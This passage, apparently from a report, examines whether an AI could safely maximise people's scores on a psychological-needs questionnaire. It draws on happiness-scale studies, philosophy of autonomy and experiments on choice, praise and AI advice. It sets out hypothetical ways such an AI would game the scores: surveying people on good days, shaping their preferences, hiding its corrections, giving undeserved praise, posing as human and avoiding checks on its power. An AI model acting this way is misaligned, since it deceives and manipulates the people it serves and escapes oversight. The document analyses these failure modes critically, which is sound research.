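This is about 4.5 for A and 5.1 for B, so B is now happier. The new scale enlarges differences among the happiest people, and B has more of those people. The ranking stays the same under every such change only if the two groups have exactly the same spread.

In the article's empirical appendix, Bond and Lang rejected equal spreads in every case they tested, and they reversed nine well-known findings. In a ranking of 59 countries, Nigeria came fifth if happiness follows a bell curve, first if the scale stretches out the happiest people, and last if it stretches out the unhappiest. On the bell-curve assumption, an extra percentage point of unemployment did as much harm as 1.73 points of inflation. With a slight stretch at the top, a point of each did equal harm, and with a large stretch, unemployment seemed to make people happier.

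Bond and Lang observe that choosing a scale amounts to choosing how much weight to give different people. Stretching the bottom of the scale makes gains there count for more, which gives priority to the unhappy. An AI that averaged need scores would therefore take a moral position on whom to help, even if nobody had chosen that position.

Their main argument also grants that everybody turns feelings into answers in the same way, as *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) points out. Where their data let them test this assumption, they rejected it too, so local standards and differences in scale use are additional problems.

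Several economists have replied. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?*, recommend comparing medians. The median is the level of the person in the middle, and changing the spacing of the scale cannot alter which of two medians is higher. They conclude that all nine findings hold for medians. Much of the research therefore remains usable, but the median would be a bad objective, because an AI that maximised it would gain nothing by helping the people furthest below it.

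Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, examine when a new spacing of the scale can reverse a result. As Kaiser and Lepinteur explain the condition, this can happen only if the effect runs in different directions at different points on the scale. The two towns meet this condition, since the first has more people who answer at least 3 and the second has more who answer at least 4. If unemployment makes people less likely to reach each level of the scale, no spacing can make its effect on happiness appear positive.

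Kaiser and Lepinteur also investigated how unequal the steps are by asking British and American adults to drag markers along a line to show how far apart they considered the answers from 0 to 10 to be. On a measure from 0 (equal steps) to 1 (a single step covers the whole scale), the 883 people who passed the checks averaged 0.17. They then reproduced 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on well-being. About 25% changed sign under some plausible spacing, compared with about 60% if any spacing was allowed. Precise estimates were much less likely to change sign than imprecise ones.

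This is the most convincing reply because it relies on evidence about how people answer, rather than on what could happen. It is less reassuring for a maximiser. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that comparisons of size, such as how much income would make up for losing a job, varied a lot even under plausible spacings. An AI with limited resources has to make such comparisons constantly. It might know that safer jobs and better housing both increase need satisfaction and still be wrong about which to provide first.

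### When the answers have consequences

In most of these studies, the answers had few consequences. Frey and Stutzer argue that if a government set out to maximise national happiness, officials would have a reason to manipulate the figure, as they have with other targets. Some governments have lowered their reported unemployment by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. To join Europe's monetary union, countries had to keep their budget deficits within 3% of national income, and many, notably Greece and Italy, met the limit with accounting tricks. If a government could not manipulate a happiness index, it could switch to one that gave better results.

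Respondents would also have a reason to misreport. *Political economy of happiness* (2022) argues that people would answer strategically if they knew that politicians' fate depended on a happiness index. *Happiness and public policies* (2022) regards manipulation by the government as the bigger problem. This seems right for a national survey, where one person's answer hardly affects the average, so there is little reason to answer strategically.

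An AI that used each person's score to decide how to treat them would give people reasons to misreport. If it helped low scorers first, a man who wanted a better flat could report that he felt trapped. If people feared that a low score would bring unwanted interference, they would report that all was well. The two kinds of misreporting would not reliably cancel out, because they would come from different people.

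Frey and Stutzer argue mainly by analogy with unemployment figures and budget deficits. The analogy is imperfect because those figures don't measure feelings, and a government can redefine the workforce more easily than a citizen's answer. But an AI might be able to change the answers without redefining anything. Frey and Stutzer note that answers depend on the order and wording of the questions and on the respondent's mood. An AI that ran the survey would control the order and wording, and could influence the mood.

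Frey and Stutzer propose using happiness research to inform citizens and politicians, and publishing several indicators instead of maximising one. In a later paper, *The use of happiness research for public policy* (2012), they oppose what they call the "benevolent dictator" approach, in which politicians pursue happiness on people's behalf. In Tegmark's scenario of the same name, an AI has that role.

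### Errors that an optimiser could enlarge

A constant error, such as an intercept that is too high in one country, does little harm to an AI's comparison of two ways of treating the same people. Errors that change with the AI's actions are more dangerous, even when they would average out in an ordinary survey.

The effects of mood, for example, largely cancel in an ordinary survey, because it reaches some people on good days and others on bad ones. Suppose mood shifts a person's score from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and an AI can predict these shifts. By asking each person on the best of seven days, the AI would raise the average score by about 0.7 points without improving anybody's life.

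An independent body could prevent this by deciding when to ask, whom to ask and in what order. It could do much less about the comparisons people make and the standards they use, because an AI would change these by changing people's lives, not the survey. If an AI gave people weaker chess opponents or narrowed their sense of what was possible, their answers would be affected no matter who collected them.

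Statistical corrections would remove some errors, but they would also give the AI more answers to influence. A vignette correction raises the adjusted scores of people who give a fictional person low ratings, on the assumption that they rate their own lives strictly too. If an AI persuaded people that a fictional woman whose parents chose her job had almost no freedom, their own adjusted autonomy scores would rise.

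## Philosophical arguments about felt and real autonomy

Even an AI that knew exactly how free and capable people felt might pursue the wrong thing, because people can feel free and capable without being either. For example, a woman called Ines might live on an estate that a wise and kind guardian, either a person or an AI, has run since she was small. The guardian brought her up to love orchards because it had an orchard to offer her. She believes she looks after the trees well, but she prunes badly, and the guardian corrects her mistakes at night. It could overrule any of her decisions and nobody could stop it, but it has never had to, so she doesn't know that it can.

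Ines would answer the BPNSFS honestly and get excellent scores. If the needs are feelings, an AI should treat people as her guardian treats her. If they require actual control and skill, her guardian has failed her and the scale doesn't detect it.

### Whether a need is a feeling

Self-determination theorists mostly define the needs as feelings. Ryan and Deci write of a need "to feel effectance and mastery", and *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) defines competence as "the feeling that one is effective". Ryan and Deci also explain behaviour by how people feel. In their account, it is the perception of being controlled that undermines a worker's initiative, while choice, structure and informative feedback only support the needs.

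How well support for a psychological need works depends on how people perceive it. *Building a Science of Motivated Persons* (Ryan, Deci and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which Chinese students saw the same controlling behaviour by teachers as less controlling than American students did. This helped to explain why the Chinese students were more autonomously motivated. By this reasoning, a guardian whose control nobody perceives doesn't frustrate anybody's need for autonomy.

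Other passages suggest that a need is more than a feeling. Ryan and Deci call the needs "objective phenomena", because going without them has measurable effects whatever a person values. They compare the needs to vitamin C, since anyone who goes without it for long enough gets scurvy, whether or not they want the vitamin. If the vitamin corresponds to the feeling of autonomy, Ines has plenty. But if it corresponds to something that the feeling usually indicates, she may be like a sailor who enjoys orange-flavoured sweets every day and still gets scurvy.

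Ryan and colleagues describe an autonomous person as "willingly engaged in activity with awareness and congruence". Ines is willing, but she is unaware of a lot. Ryan and colleagues also hold, following the psychologist Richard de Charms, that people can directly sense when their actions originate with them, because they organise those actions themselves. This is plausible when people notice the pressure on them. But Ines does organise her own day, and she could not discover by attending to her own experience that her decisions stand only because the guardian allows them.

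Ryan also co-wrote a stricter account, *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, with Calvo, Peters and colleagues. It lists three requirements for autonomy when people use technology: a feeling of willingness, no pressure or feeling of being controlled, and no deception or deliberate misinformation. Ines can report on the first two but not the third, because people don't notice successful deception. The paper adds that hiding how a technology uses people's data compromises their autonomy, especially if they would have chosen differently had they known. By the same standard, the guardian compromises Ines's autonomy when it hides its corrections, since she might otherwise have asked for pruning lessons.

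They call this an incomplete working definition. Still, it adds a condition that no feeling can satisfy, so at least one of the theory's founders doesn't always treat autonomy as purely an experience. The BPNSFS has no statement about deception.

### The experience machine

The best-known argument that feelings are not enough comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Somebody connected to it would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend, but she would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought we would have good reason to refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

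An AI that maximised need scores would build this machine if it could. A person in the tank could honestly give the top answer to all twelve satisfaction statements and the bottom answer to all twelve frustration statements, which few people with real jobs and families could do.

However, a refusal to plug in is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may distrust the machine, dislike change or have children to look after. It would also be useful to ask people whether they would leave the tank for a less pleasant life outside if they learned that they were already in it. Somebody who would refuse both to enter and to leave may be attached to the life she has. People also want things that don't improve their own lives, such as for their grandchildren to prosper after they themselves have died. A philosopher who thinks that well-being consists of experiences can therefore accept that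 people want real achievements and still insist that the person in the tank is doing well.

Self-determination theorists have a broader idea of well-being. *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) describes the needs as necessary for psychological growth and integrity as well as well-being. Some growth might be possible in the tank. If the machine simulated chess accurately, a person could become a good player there, although the friends she seemed to play against would not exist. Ines has real trees and real friends but little skill. If she wants to prune well, and not only to believe that she does, by Nozick's argument the guardian has not given her what she wants.

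### Where a person's desires come from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), which John Christman revised in 2025, distinguishes autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns whether people can act on their desires, while autonomy concerns whether the desires are their own. According to Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to move her to act. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes fails this test, but Ines passes it because she loves the orchard and is glad that she does.

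But according to the encyclopedia, manipulation or oppression can taint people's judgements about their desires as much as the desires themselves. The guardian may have shaped Ines's approval of her desires, and asking whether she approves of that approval doesn't help, because the guardian may have shaped that too.

Christman and Alfred Mele have therefore argued that autonomy depends partly on a person's history. Imagine two women who are equally devoted to gardening. One came to love it over many years, during which she could have given it up. The other was a keen sailor until somebody altered her brain in her sleep. They feel the same, but it is hard to believe that the second woman is governing her own life, and only her history explains why.

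The difficulty for historical accounts is specifying which histories are acceptable. Nobody chooses her own upbringing, and according to the encyclopedia, a plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous. One answer is to disqualify only desires whose formation distorted or prevented reflection. The guardian could then bring Ines up to love orchards as long as she remained able to question that love, for example by reading about other lives and trying other work. If the guardian prevented her from ever doubting it, her love of orchards would not count as her own.

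Ines may not know which of these happened, so we could not find out by giving her a questionnaire. If the guardian were an AI, a record of what it had shown her and why would be better evidence.

### A kind master

Even if the guardian left Ines able to question her upbringing, it could still overrule her. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, defines freedom as not being "subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other", which philosophers call non-domination. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit traces the idea to ancient Rome, where people illustrated it with the slave of a kind master. The slave was unfree because he had a master, even if he could do as he liked all day.

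Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner argue, in Dahl and Nexø's summary, that a husband, a master or a king who can interfere with impunity makes others unfree even if he never interferes, not least because the possibility changes how they behave. For example, a wife may keep her opinions to herself to stay in her husband's favour. Ines has no such reason to be careful, since she doesn't know about the guardian's power.

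Two other reasons for calling her unfree remain. The first is that the guardian may change its mind, or somebody worse may take its place. If the guardian is an AI, somebody may retrain it. The second is that being in another's power is bad in itself, however reliably kind the other is. The first is reason enough to worry about any real AI. The second is more controversial, and a person who cares only about how well lives go may reject it.

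An AI may not count as a master in the relevant sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes domination as usually a power over other people, with slavery as the most obvious case. An AI with no will of its own perhaps cannot dominate anyone, but the people who control it can.

Even if the guardian showed restraint, Ines would be free in Pettit's sense only if she had some protection that didn't depend on its goodwill, such as a court that could overrule it or a secure right to leave. If she never learned of the court, her daily life and her scores would be the same with or without it, so an AI that maximised the scores would have no reason to accept such a court.

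Self-determination theorists can reply that Pettit is describing political freedom, while they are describing a psychological need. Ryan and colleagues cite research in prisons, where guards who support prisoners' autonomy can help them accept the rules as their own. These prisoners' need for autonomy is better met, although they are still locked up. The two theories don't contradict each other here, but an AI's designers would have to decide whether the prisoners' confinement counts against the AI.

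Some philosophers count independence from other people's control as part of autonomy. On their view, a person living under severe constraint is not autonomous, even if she freely chose that life. This would exclude a nun who has vowed obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the main objection, which is that "autonomous" would then apply only to ways of life that the theorist finds acceptable. Non-domination is less open to this objection, because a convent does not have unchecked power over a nun who can leave.

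*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. If so, an AI should not trade autonomy against the other needs. The paper's claim seems too strong for small losses. People accept a boss in return for a salary, and few of them seem to be making a mistake. The claim is more plausible for a loss like Ines's, which covers her whole life and which she never agreed to.

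### Learning to want less

A fox in one of Aesop's fables cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, meaning one that a person forms because her options are poor. Suppose that Ines once wanted to be an engineer, but the guardian kept no books on engineering and she came to think the subject dull. She can now truthfully report that her decisions reflect what she wants, because what she wants has changed. She still uses the scale the same way, whereas people whose standards shift may use it differently.

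*Human autonomy at risk* lists adaptive preferences among the challenges from AI that have received much less attention than online manipulation. An AI that maximised need scores by encouraging adaptive preferences would be engaging in a form of the reward hacking that Kirk and colleagues describe.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum avoid this problem by judging societies on people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten, including freedom of movement, opportunities to develop one's thinking, and some control over one's political and material surroundings. Ines lacks that control even if she is content.

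Self-determination theorists have tried to connect the two approaches. Ryan and colleagues describe a study of Americans and Indians by DeHaan, Hirai and Ryan, in which people with more of Nussbaum's capabilities reported more vitality, happiness, meaning and life satisfaction. Need satisfaction and frustration accounted for much of this link. But most of the people in the study presumably felt autonomous because they had some real control over their lives, so their answers don't show what would happen to people who had the feeling without the control. The study therefore doesn't establish that capabilities matter mainly because they satisfy needs, or that an AI could supply the satisfaction directly.

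A similar pair of studies, with participants from six nations, measured people's perceived access to what John Rawls called primary goods, the things people need to pursue whatever matters to them. Measuring perceived access would not reveal Ines's situation either, because she wrongly believes she is in charge of the orchard.

Dismissing what deprived people say would also be a mistake. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, doubts that typical victims of oppression have histories that "effectively prevent reflection altogether". A woman who takes the job her parents chose may have thought hard about what refusing would cost her. She may want better options but not want anyone else to choose for her. According to the encyclopedia entry, autonomy protects people from paternalism, so an AI that classed poor people's wishes as adaptive would have an excuse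 to overrule those least able to resist.

A better response is to give people more options and see whether they change their minds. If the guardian offered Ines engineering books and a place at a college, and after a year there she still preferred the orchard, it would have much better evidence that she wanted the orchard.

### Whether a lack that nobody feels does harm

A self-determination theorist could try to avoid choosing between these philosophical views by arguing that a blocked need eventually does visible damage. If Ines really lacks autonomy, she should start to languish, as the sailor gets scurvy, and a guardian that looked beyond her questionnaire would notice.

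The evidence for this reply concerns people who *feel* less autonomous. Chen and colleagues' tests on students with little desire for more autonomy, for example, relied on how autonomous the students felt. Ines, however, feels autonomous. To show that she was harmed by a lack of control she didn't feel, researchers would need to measure separately how much control she had.

Research on parents suggests that such harm may not always appear. Ryan and colleagues cite a study in which toddlers whose parents supported their autonomy at age two became more willing to comply over the next year and a half. These children seem to have done well even though their parents had almost complete power over them. Ines's case differs because children grow up and leave, and her guardian has made no plans for her to do so.

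Suppose Ines stays healthy, curious and energetic until she dies. By Ryan and Deci's criterion, nothing has blocked her need for autonomy, because blocking it would have had observable effects. Pettit would still call her unfree. The appeal to harm therefore can't reconcile the two theories in the case where they disagree.

The reply works better for competence. If the guardian stopped correcting Ines's mistakes for one winter, her bad pruning would show in the trees. She has also failed to grow as a pruner, and Ryan and Deci expect growth to suffer when a need goes unmet. The guardian could observe both without asking her anything.

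### What more statistics could not settle

Better psychological testing would not decide between these views. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) examine construct validation, the procedure psychologists use to show that a questionnaire measures some aspect of well-being. Researchers start from a plausible theory of what they want to measure, then check that people's answers track it and that the scores relate to other things as existing knowledge would suggest. Alexandrova and Haybron think this procedure is sound in principle, but argue that in practice psychologists rely too much on the statistics and too little on theories of well-being.

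One problem is that very different measures can pass. Part of the evidence for a popular life satisfaction scale was a correlation of 0.43 between the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois and interviewers' ratings of how active and oriented towards learning they were. This is adequate by the field's standards but leaves more than 80% of the variation in the scores unexplained. Alexandrova and Haybron also discuss a global survey in which people's evaluations of their lives were more closely related to material prosperity, while their feelings were more closely related to whether they had been treated with respect, had friends to count on, had learned something new and had chosen how to spend their time. These correlations don't show which is the better measure of well-being. A self-determination theorist would presumably prefer the measure of feelings, because it is closer to the three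 needs, but that preference would come from the theory.

Choosing questionnaire items statistically can also remove the most important ones. One widely used mood questionnaire began as a long list of English words, which was shortened using factor analysis. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but not joy, sadness or anxiety.

The BPNSFS has a better basis, since the needs it covers come from a theory of well-being. But Chen and colleagues dropped the statement about having a real say for statistical reasons, and those statistics could not show whether having a say is part of autonomy.

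Suppose psychologists wrote one scale for how much control people feel they have and another for how much they actually have. In an ordinary population, most people who feel in control have some control, so both scales would probably be related to health and happiness. People like Ines, who would score high on one scale and low on the other, would be too rare to affect the results. If there were thousands of them, researchers would see that the scales measured different things, but they would still need an argument about well-being to decide which one an AI should maximise.

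Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to assess "normative validity" too, meaning how well a measure reflects what is important about the thing it measures. They admit that this is hard because philosophers disagree about what is important. They also admit that they illustrate the problem without documenting how common it is. The BPNSFS would pass a weak version of their test, since feeling autonomous matters on almost any theory of well-being. This makes the scale a reasonable measure, but it doesn't show that an AI could safely maximise its scores.

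### The verdicts on Ines

| View | Autonomy | Competence | What the guardian would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs are feelings | Met | Met | Nothing |
| Needs are ways of functioning | Doubtful, because she is willing but unaware | Not met, because she isn't improving | Let her learn from her mistakes |
| No deception (Calvo and colleagues) | Compromised | No verdict | Tell her about the corrections and its power |
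| Experience machine | Not met, if she wants real control | Not met, if she wants real skill | Give her the control and skill she thinks she has |
| Historical accounts | Depends on whether she could question her upbringing | No verdict | Show her other ways to live |
| Non-domination (Pettit) | She is unfree | No verdict | Accept a check that it cannot remove |
| Capabilities (Sen and Nussbaum) | She lacks control over her surroundings | Depends on her opportunities to learn | Give her real options |

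The changes in the last column are compatible. A guardian could teach Ines to prune, tell her the truth, help her to try other work and answer to a court. If she was still content afterwards, the result could be acceptable on every view in the table, including the view that needs are feelings. Designers could therefore agree on much of what an AI should do without agreeing on what autonomy is.

The need scores would give the AI little reason to make these changes. In her first season of pruning unaided, Ines would probably damage some trees and feel less capable than before. An AI that relied only on her scores would count that season as a loss, which it could avoid by continuing to correct her work at night.

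## Experiments in which felt autonomy or competence departs from the real thing

For decades, psychologists studying motivation have changed how free or capable people feel, often with just a sentence or a trivial choice. Some of their experiments changed the feelings that need scores measure while people's actual control or skill stayed much the same. Trials with AI assistants are newer, and few measure both what people feel and what they can do.

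### Choices that change almost nothing

*The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) pooled 41 studies that compared people who had a choice with people who had less choice or none. It reports each effect as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's results are spread.

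Giving people a choice raised their perceived competence by 0.59 standard deviations in the eight samples that measured it. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a choice felt more capable than 72% of the people without one. Performance on the task rose by 0.32, so part of this feeling may have been accurate. But when researchers later tested what people had learned, the gain was only 0.10, which could be chance.

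These averages come from different sets of studies, and only four samples measured both felt competence and learning. Cordova and Lepper (1996) studied children playing a computer game that taught mathematics, and let some of them choose details such as their icon. Tafarodi and others (1999) let some adults choose the names in a reading task, and published another experiment with irrelevant choices in 2002. In Tafarodi's experiments, each person without a choice received the options somebody else had picked, so both groups did the same tasks. Where an experiment had two measures of felt competence, the table gives their average.

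| Experiment | People | Effect on felt competence (d) | Effect on learning (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordova and Lepper (1996) | 56 children | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Tafarodi and others (1999) | 43 adults | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| Tafarodi and others (2002) | 52 women | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Tafarodi and others (2002) | 55 men | 0.80 | −0.51 |

Felt competence rose in all four samples, and learning improved in two. The samples are so small that each estimated effect could be off by about half a standard deviation. On a rough calculation, three of the four gains in felt competence are clearly above zero, but none of the effects on learning is clearly different from zero. The men who felt more capable may have learned less or the same amount.

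Patall and colleagues found that choices that could not affect learning, such as the icon in the mathematics game, raised intrinsic motivation by 0.59, compared with 0.24 for choices that could affect learning and 0.16 for a choice between activities. Self-determination theorists, by contrast, expect choices to work best when they let people act on their own values, goals or interests. An AI that maximised motivation might therefore let people choose the colour of their front door while it decided where they lived and worked.

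This ranking is uncertain. It holds if every study estimates the same underlying effect, but not if the effect varies between studies, which is more realistic. An experiment by Reeve and others with 66 adults also counts against it. Choosing among versions of a task raised motivation by only 0.19, while adding choices about how to go about the task brought the effect to 1.04. The finding that trivial choices affect motivation is more secure, since it is clear whether or not the effect is assumed to vary between studies.

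Even that effect can be hard to reproduce. In two experiments in aerobics classes, some participants rated pieces of music, and the experimenters told them the class would use music that reflected their own and other people's preferences. The comparison group had the same music but no say in it. In Dwyer (1995), people who thought they had influenced the music felt far more competent than the comparison group (0.97). In Wheeler (1992), they felt only slightly more competent (0.14) and reported more tension.

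Choice can also raise felt and real competence together. Patall, Cooper and Wynn (2010), in *The Effectiveness and Relative Importance of Choice in the Classroom*, randomly gave some pupils in each class a choice of homework for one unit and swapped the groups for the next. When pupils had a choice, they felt more competent about their homework and did better in the unit test. An AI that measured only felt competence could not distinguish this kind of choice from the irrelevant kind.

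The 2008 meta-analysis doesn't include felt autonomy among its nine outcomes. The closest is pressure or tension, which choice didn't noticeably change in the three samples where it was measured. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that small choices can raise felt competence and motivation, but only indirect evidence that they make people feel autonomous.

### Who people think made the choice

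What people believe about a choice sometimes affects them more than the choice itself. Patall and colleagues cite a 1965 experiment in which people found it less unpleasant to eat grasshoppers or give themselves electric shocks when they felt they had chosen to. They also cite Ellen Langer's finding that making a choice can make people more confident and more willing to take risks, even when chance alone determines the outcome.

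In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (1999), some American children chose a category of anagrams to solve, such as animals or food, while others were told that either the experimenter or their mother had chosen it. The researchers then recorded how long the children kept solving anagrams when they were free to stop. White children continued longest after choosing for themselves. Asian American children continued longer after their own choice than after the experimenter's (a difference of 1.15), but longest when they thought their mother had chosen (1.06 more than after their own choice).

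Self-determination theory is consistent with this result, because a child who trusts her mother may willingly accept her mother's choice. But the children relied on the experimenter to tell them who had chosen. An AI could likewise make its decisions more welcome by attributing them to a parent, a doctor or an elected council.

People seem to react badly when they sense pressure behind a choice. Moller, Deci and Ryan (2006) tried to explain why choosing energises people in some experiments and tires them in others. They found that an open choice helped people persist and perform well, while a choice with a subtle push towards one option wore them out. A sham choice may therefore be of little use to an AI unless the AI hides the pressure well. It could also make pressure unnecessary by shaping people's preferences beforehand, as the guardian did with Ines and the orchard.

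### Praise and criticism

Felt competence is easier to change than felt autonomy, because people often depend on others to tell them how well they are doing. Vallerand and Reid (1984), in *On the causal effects of perceived competence on intrinsic motivation*, asked male undergraduates to balance on a stabilometer, an unstable platform. The 84 who found this at least moderately interesting returned for a second session, in which each received praise, criticism or no comment. Praise raised their perceived competence and intrinsic motivation, and criticism lowered both.

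Experimenters have also invented results outright. In one experiment, students thought a computer was timing their runs, but the program generated false results according to the group they were in. Students who received bad results felt less competent afterwards, although the results had nothing to do with how fast they had run.

Children respond similarly. In *The impact of feedback valence and communication style on intrinsic motivation*, Mabbe, Soenens and colleagues (2018) gave puzzles to 110 schoolchildren with an average age of nearly eleven. The experimental condition determined whether a child was told she had done well or badly compared with others her age, and whether the experimenter spoke in an inviting or a pressuring way. Both the feedback and the speaking style affected how competent and autonomous the children felt. The children's ratings of these feelings helped explain how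 interesting they found the puzzles and how long they persisted with a harder one.

The result about persistence complicates the case against undeserved praise. A child who wrongly believes she is good at puzzles may keep at them until she is. The praise could then be an easy way to build real competence, and an AI that used it would not be cheating her, as long as she had difficult puzzles to practise on. But an AI rewarded for her feeling of competence would have less reason to give her harder puzzles than to praise her, since she might fail at them.

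Positive feedback has a moderate effect on average. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), which covers 128 studies, reports an effect of 0.33 on how much people return to an activity in their own time and 0.31 on how interesting they say it is. Mabbe and colleagues note that the first effect did not extend to children. The wording also matters. They describe an experiment in which students who heard "Good, you're doing as you should" had less intrinsic motivation than students who heard praise without the "should".

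People may also give less weight to praise from a machine. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* describes an earlier experiment in which some students who thought a computer had marked their essays dismissed its compliments because they assumed it gave everyone the same ones. The paper also reports a newer trial in which 27 programming students had two tutoring sessions by text. They believed that one tutor was human and the other an AI, but the same person wrote the replies in both. The students rated how far each session had supported their autonomy and satisfied their needs for competence and relatedness.

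The typical ratings for autonomy support and relatedness were higher when the students thought the tutor was human. None of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, which is unsurprising with so few students. In interviews, however, students often doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found its encouragement artificial. If a larger trial confirmed the difference in relatedness, an AI could raise relatedness scores by posing as a human. This would not always help, because some students were more anxious about making mistakes in front of a human.

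### Support for all three needs at once

Most of these experiments changed one thing and measured motivation. In *Manipulating autonomy, competence, and relatedness support in a game‐learning context*, Sheldon and Filak (2008) varied support for all three needs independently while people learned a game, which gave eight combinations. They measured need satisfaction as well as mood, motivation and how well people played.

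Support for competence and relatedness affected most of the outcomes, and people's ratings of the corresponding needs accounted for these effects. Sheldon and Filak report no comparable main effects for autonomy support, although people who felt more autonomous did have better outcomes. This might be because a short game leaves little room to feel free or unfree. If so, an AI might more easily raise scores for competence and relatedness than for autonomy, at least over a short period.

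Sheldon and Filak could compare the effects of supporting and thwarting people's needs because their experiment included a neutral group that received neither treatment. Thwarting had the bigger effect, which agrees with the theory's view that frustration does particular harm. An AI might therefore raise scores most quickly by removing unpleasant experiences, including useful ones such as honest criticism of a person's work.

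### Work done with an AI's help

People who work with an AI can feel capable because they produced something good, even if they don't understand it. To find out whether this happens, a trial has to measure how capable people feel and then test them without the AI. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* summarises several small studies of software students that come close to doing this.

In an experiment by Choudhuri and others, 22 students did three short software tasks, some with ChatGPT and some with traditional resources such as web pages. The ChatGPT users were no more productive and felt no more capable, but they were more frustrated. Their sense of capability therefore seems to have matched their performance. The experiment was too small to establish that this is typical, and today's AI systems do much more of the work by themselves.

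In another experiment, by Anderson and others, ten advanced students had three hours to make a difficult change to a program they hadn't seen before. Half could use ChatGPT. Some students who understood the program only moderately well finished the task with ChatGPT, while students with a similar understanding and no AI did not. Finishing the task was therefore no longer a sign of how well a student understood the program.

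The BPNSFS does not account for this. One of its competence statements is that the respondent feels able to complete difficult tasks, but it does not specify whether she may use an AI. Without deceiving herself, a student might answer 5 if she is thinking of an ordinary working day, when she can use one, and 2 if she is thinking of an exam, when she can't.

The higher competence rating may even be accurate, since a person who can reliably get a result with a tool has a real ability. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet is still competent, and she can tell when the spreadsheet is wrong. But the students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* who relied most on AI could no longer evaluate the code it wrote. They lost control of the design and then of the code, and became stuck in a program they had built but could not understand, which made them rely on the AI even more.

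Like Ines's guardian, an AI that maximised felt competence would have little reason to let a student struggle until she understood the code. Skipping the struggle might suit her if she only wanted working software, but not if she wanted to become a software engineer.

### Following an AI's advice

The evidence on autonomy comes mainly from studies of advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at Britain's AI Security Institute ran a trial with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

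Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. People were not noticeably more cautious when the advice had bigger consequences or was harder to reverse. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. Giving the AI access to a person's details slightly raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

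Luettgau and colleagues detected no lasting benefit from this influence. They combined ten questionnaires about mood, health and satisfaction into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, and at the follow-up the two groups did not clearly differ. People who had followed the advice reported more improvement than people who hadn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Those who followed the advice may have benefited from it, or they may have been readier to make changes in their lives.

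The comparison with hobbies cannot show whether talking to the AI was better than not talking to it, because everyone in the trial had a conversation. A filter also replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial doesn't show whether people would have followed bad advice as readily as good advice.

Luettgau and colleagues found that an AI can affect important decisions after a single short conversation. The 75.6% does not measure lost autonomy, since people can follow advice autonomously. The ten questionnaires included no need scale, so the study cannot show whether the people who followed the advice felt willing or pressured. For anyone who shares Pettit's view of freedom, the AI's influence is a reason to ask who controls it, however willing its users feel.

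There is also evidence that people keep some independence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make a donation decision with real consequences after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. Yet donations were about the same in all three groups.

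The two trials are less contradictory than they look. Luettgau and colleagues relied on self-reports, and some participants may have claimed to follow the advice because they thought the researchers expected it. Maier and colleagues observed what people did, but only in a single decision about a donation. People may be more open to advice when they have a problem they want to solve. They also seem to pay some attention to an AI's reasons, since few people in an experiment by Landes and others adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

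Advice may have a slower effect on people's relationships. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to an AI about relationships for five days in a row. For one group, the AI remembered earlier conversations; for another, it had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user; and for a third, it had no personal information. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they thought it was, more than personalisation did. Using the AI could also change how willing people said they were to ask other people for advice.

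This matters for relatedness as well as autonomy. If a man starts taking his troubles to an AI instead of his brother, he may feel well supported while he and his brother drift apart. Five days is too short to find out whether this happens. A need questionnaire might also miss it, because he could be thinking of the AI when he rates how close he feels to those who care for him.

### Users who notice what they have lost

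Unlike Ines, who never finds out that she prunes badly, many users of real AI systems think their skills are declining. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent on AI.

One respondent, a programmer who had come to spend more time reviewing code than writing it, had noticed a decline in coding skill. Another, a student, was getting better grades with AI but admitted to learning less. A third wondered whether "maybe I don't actually have as many skills as I think I do". These people had recognised the difference between felt and real competence themselves, so a need questionnaire might well have picked up their doubts.

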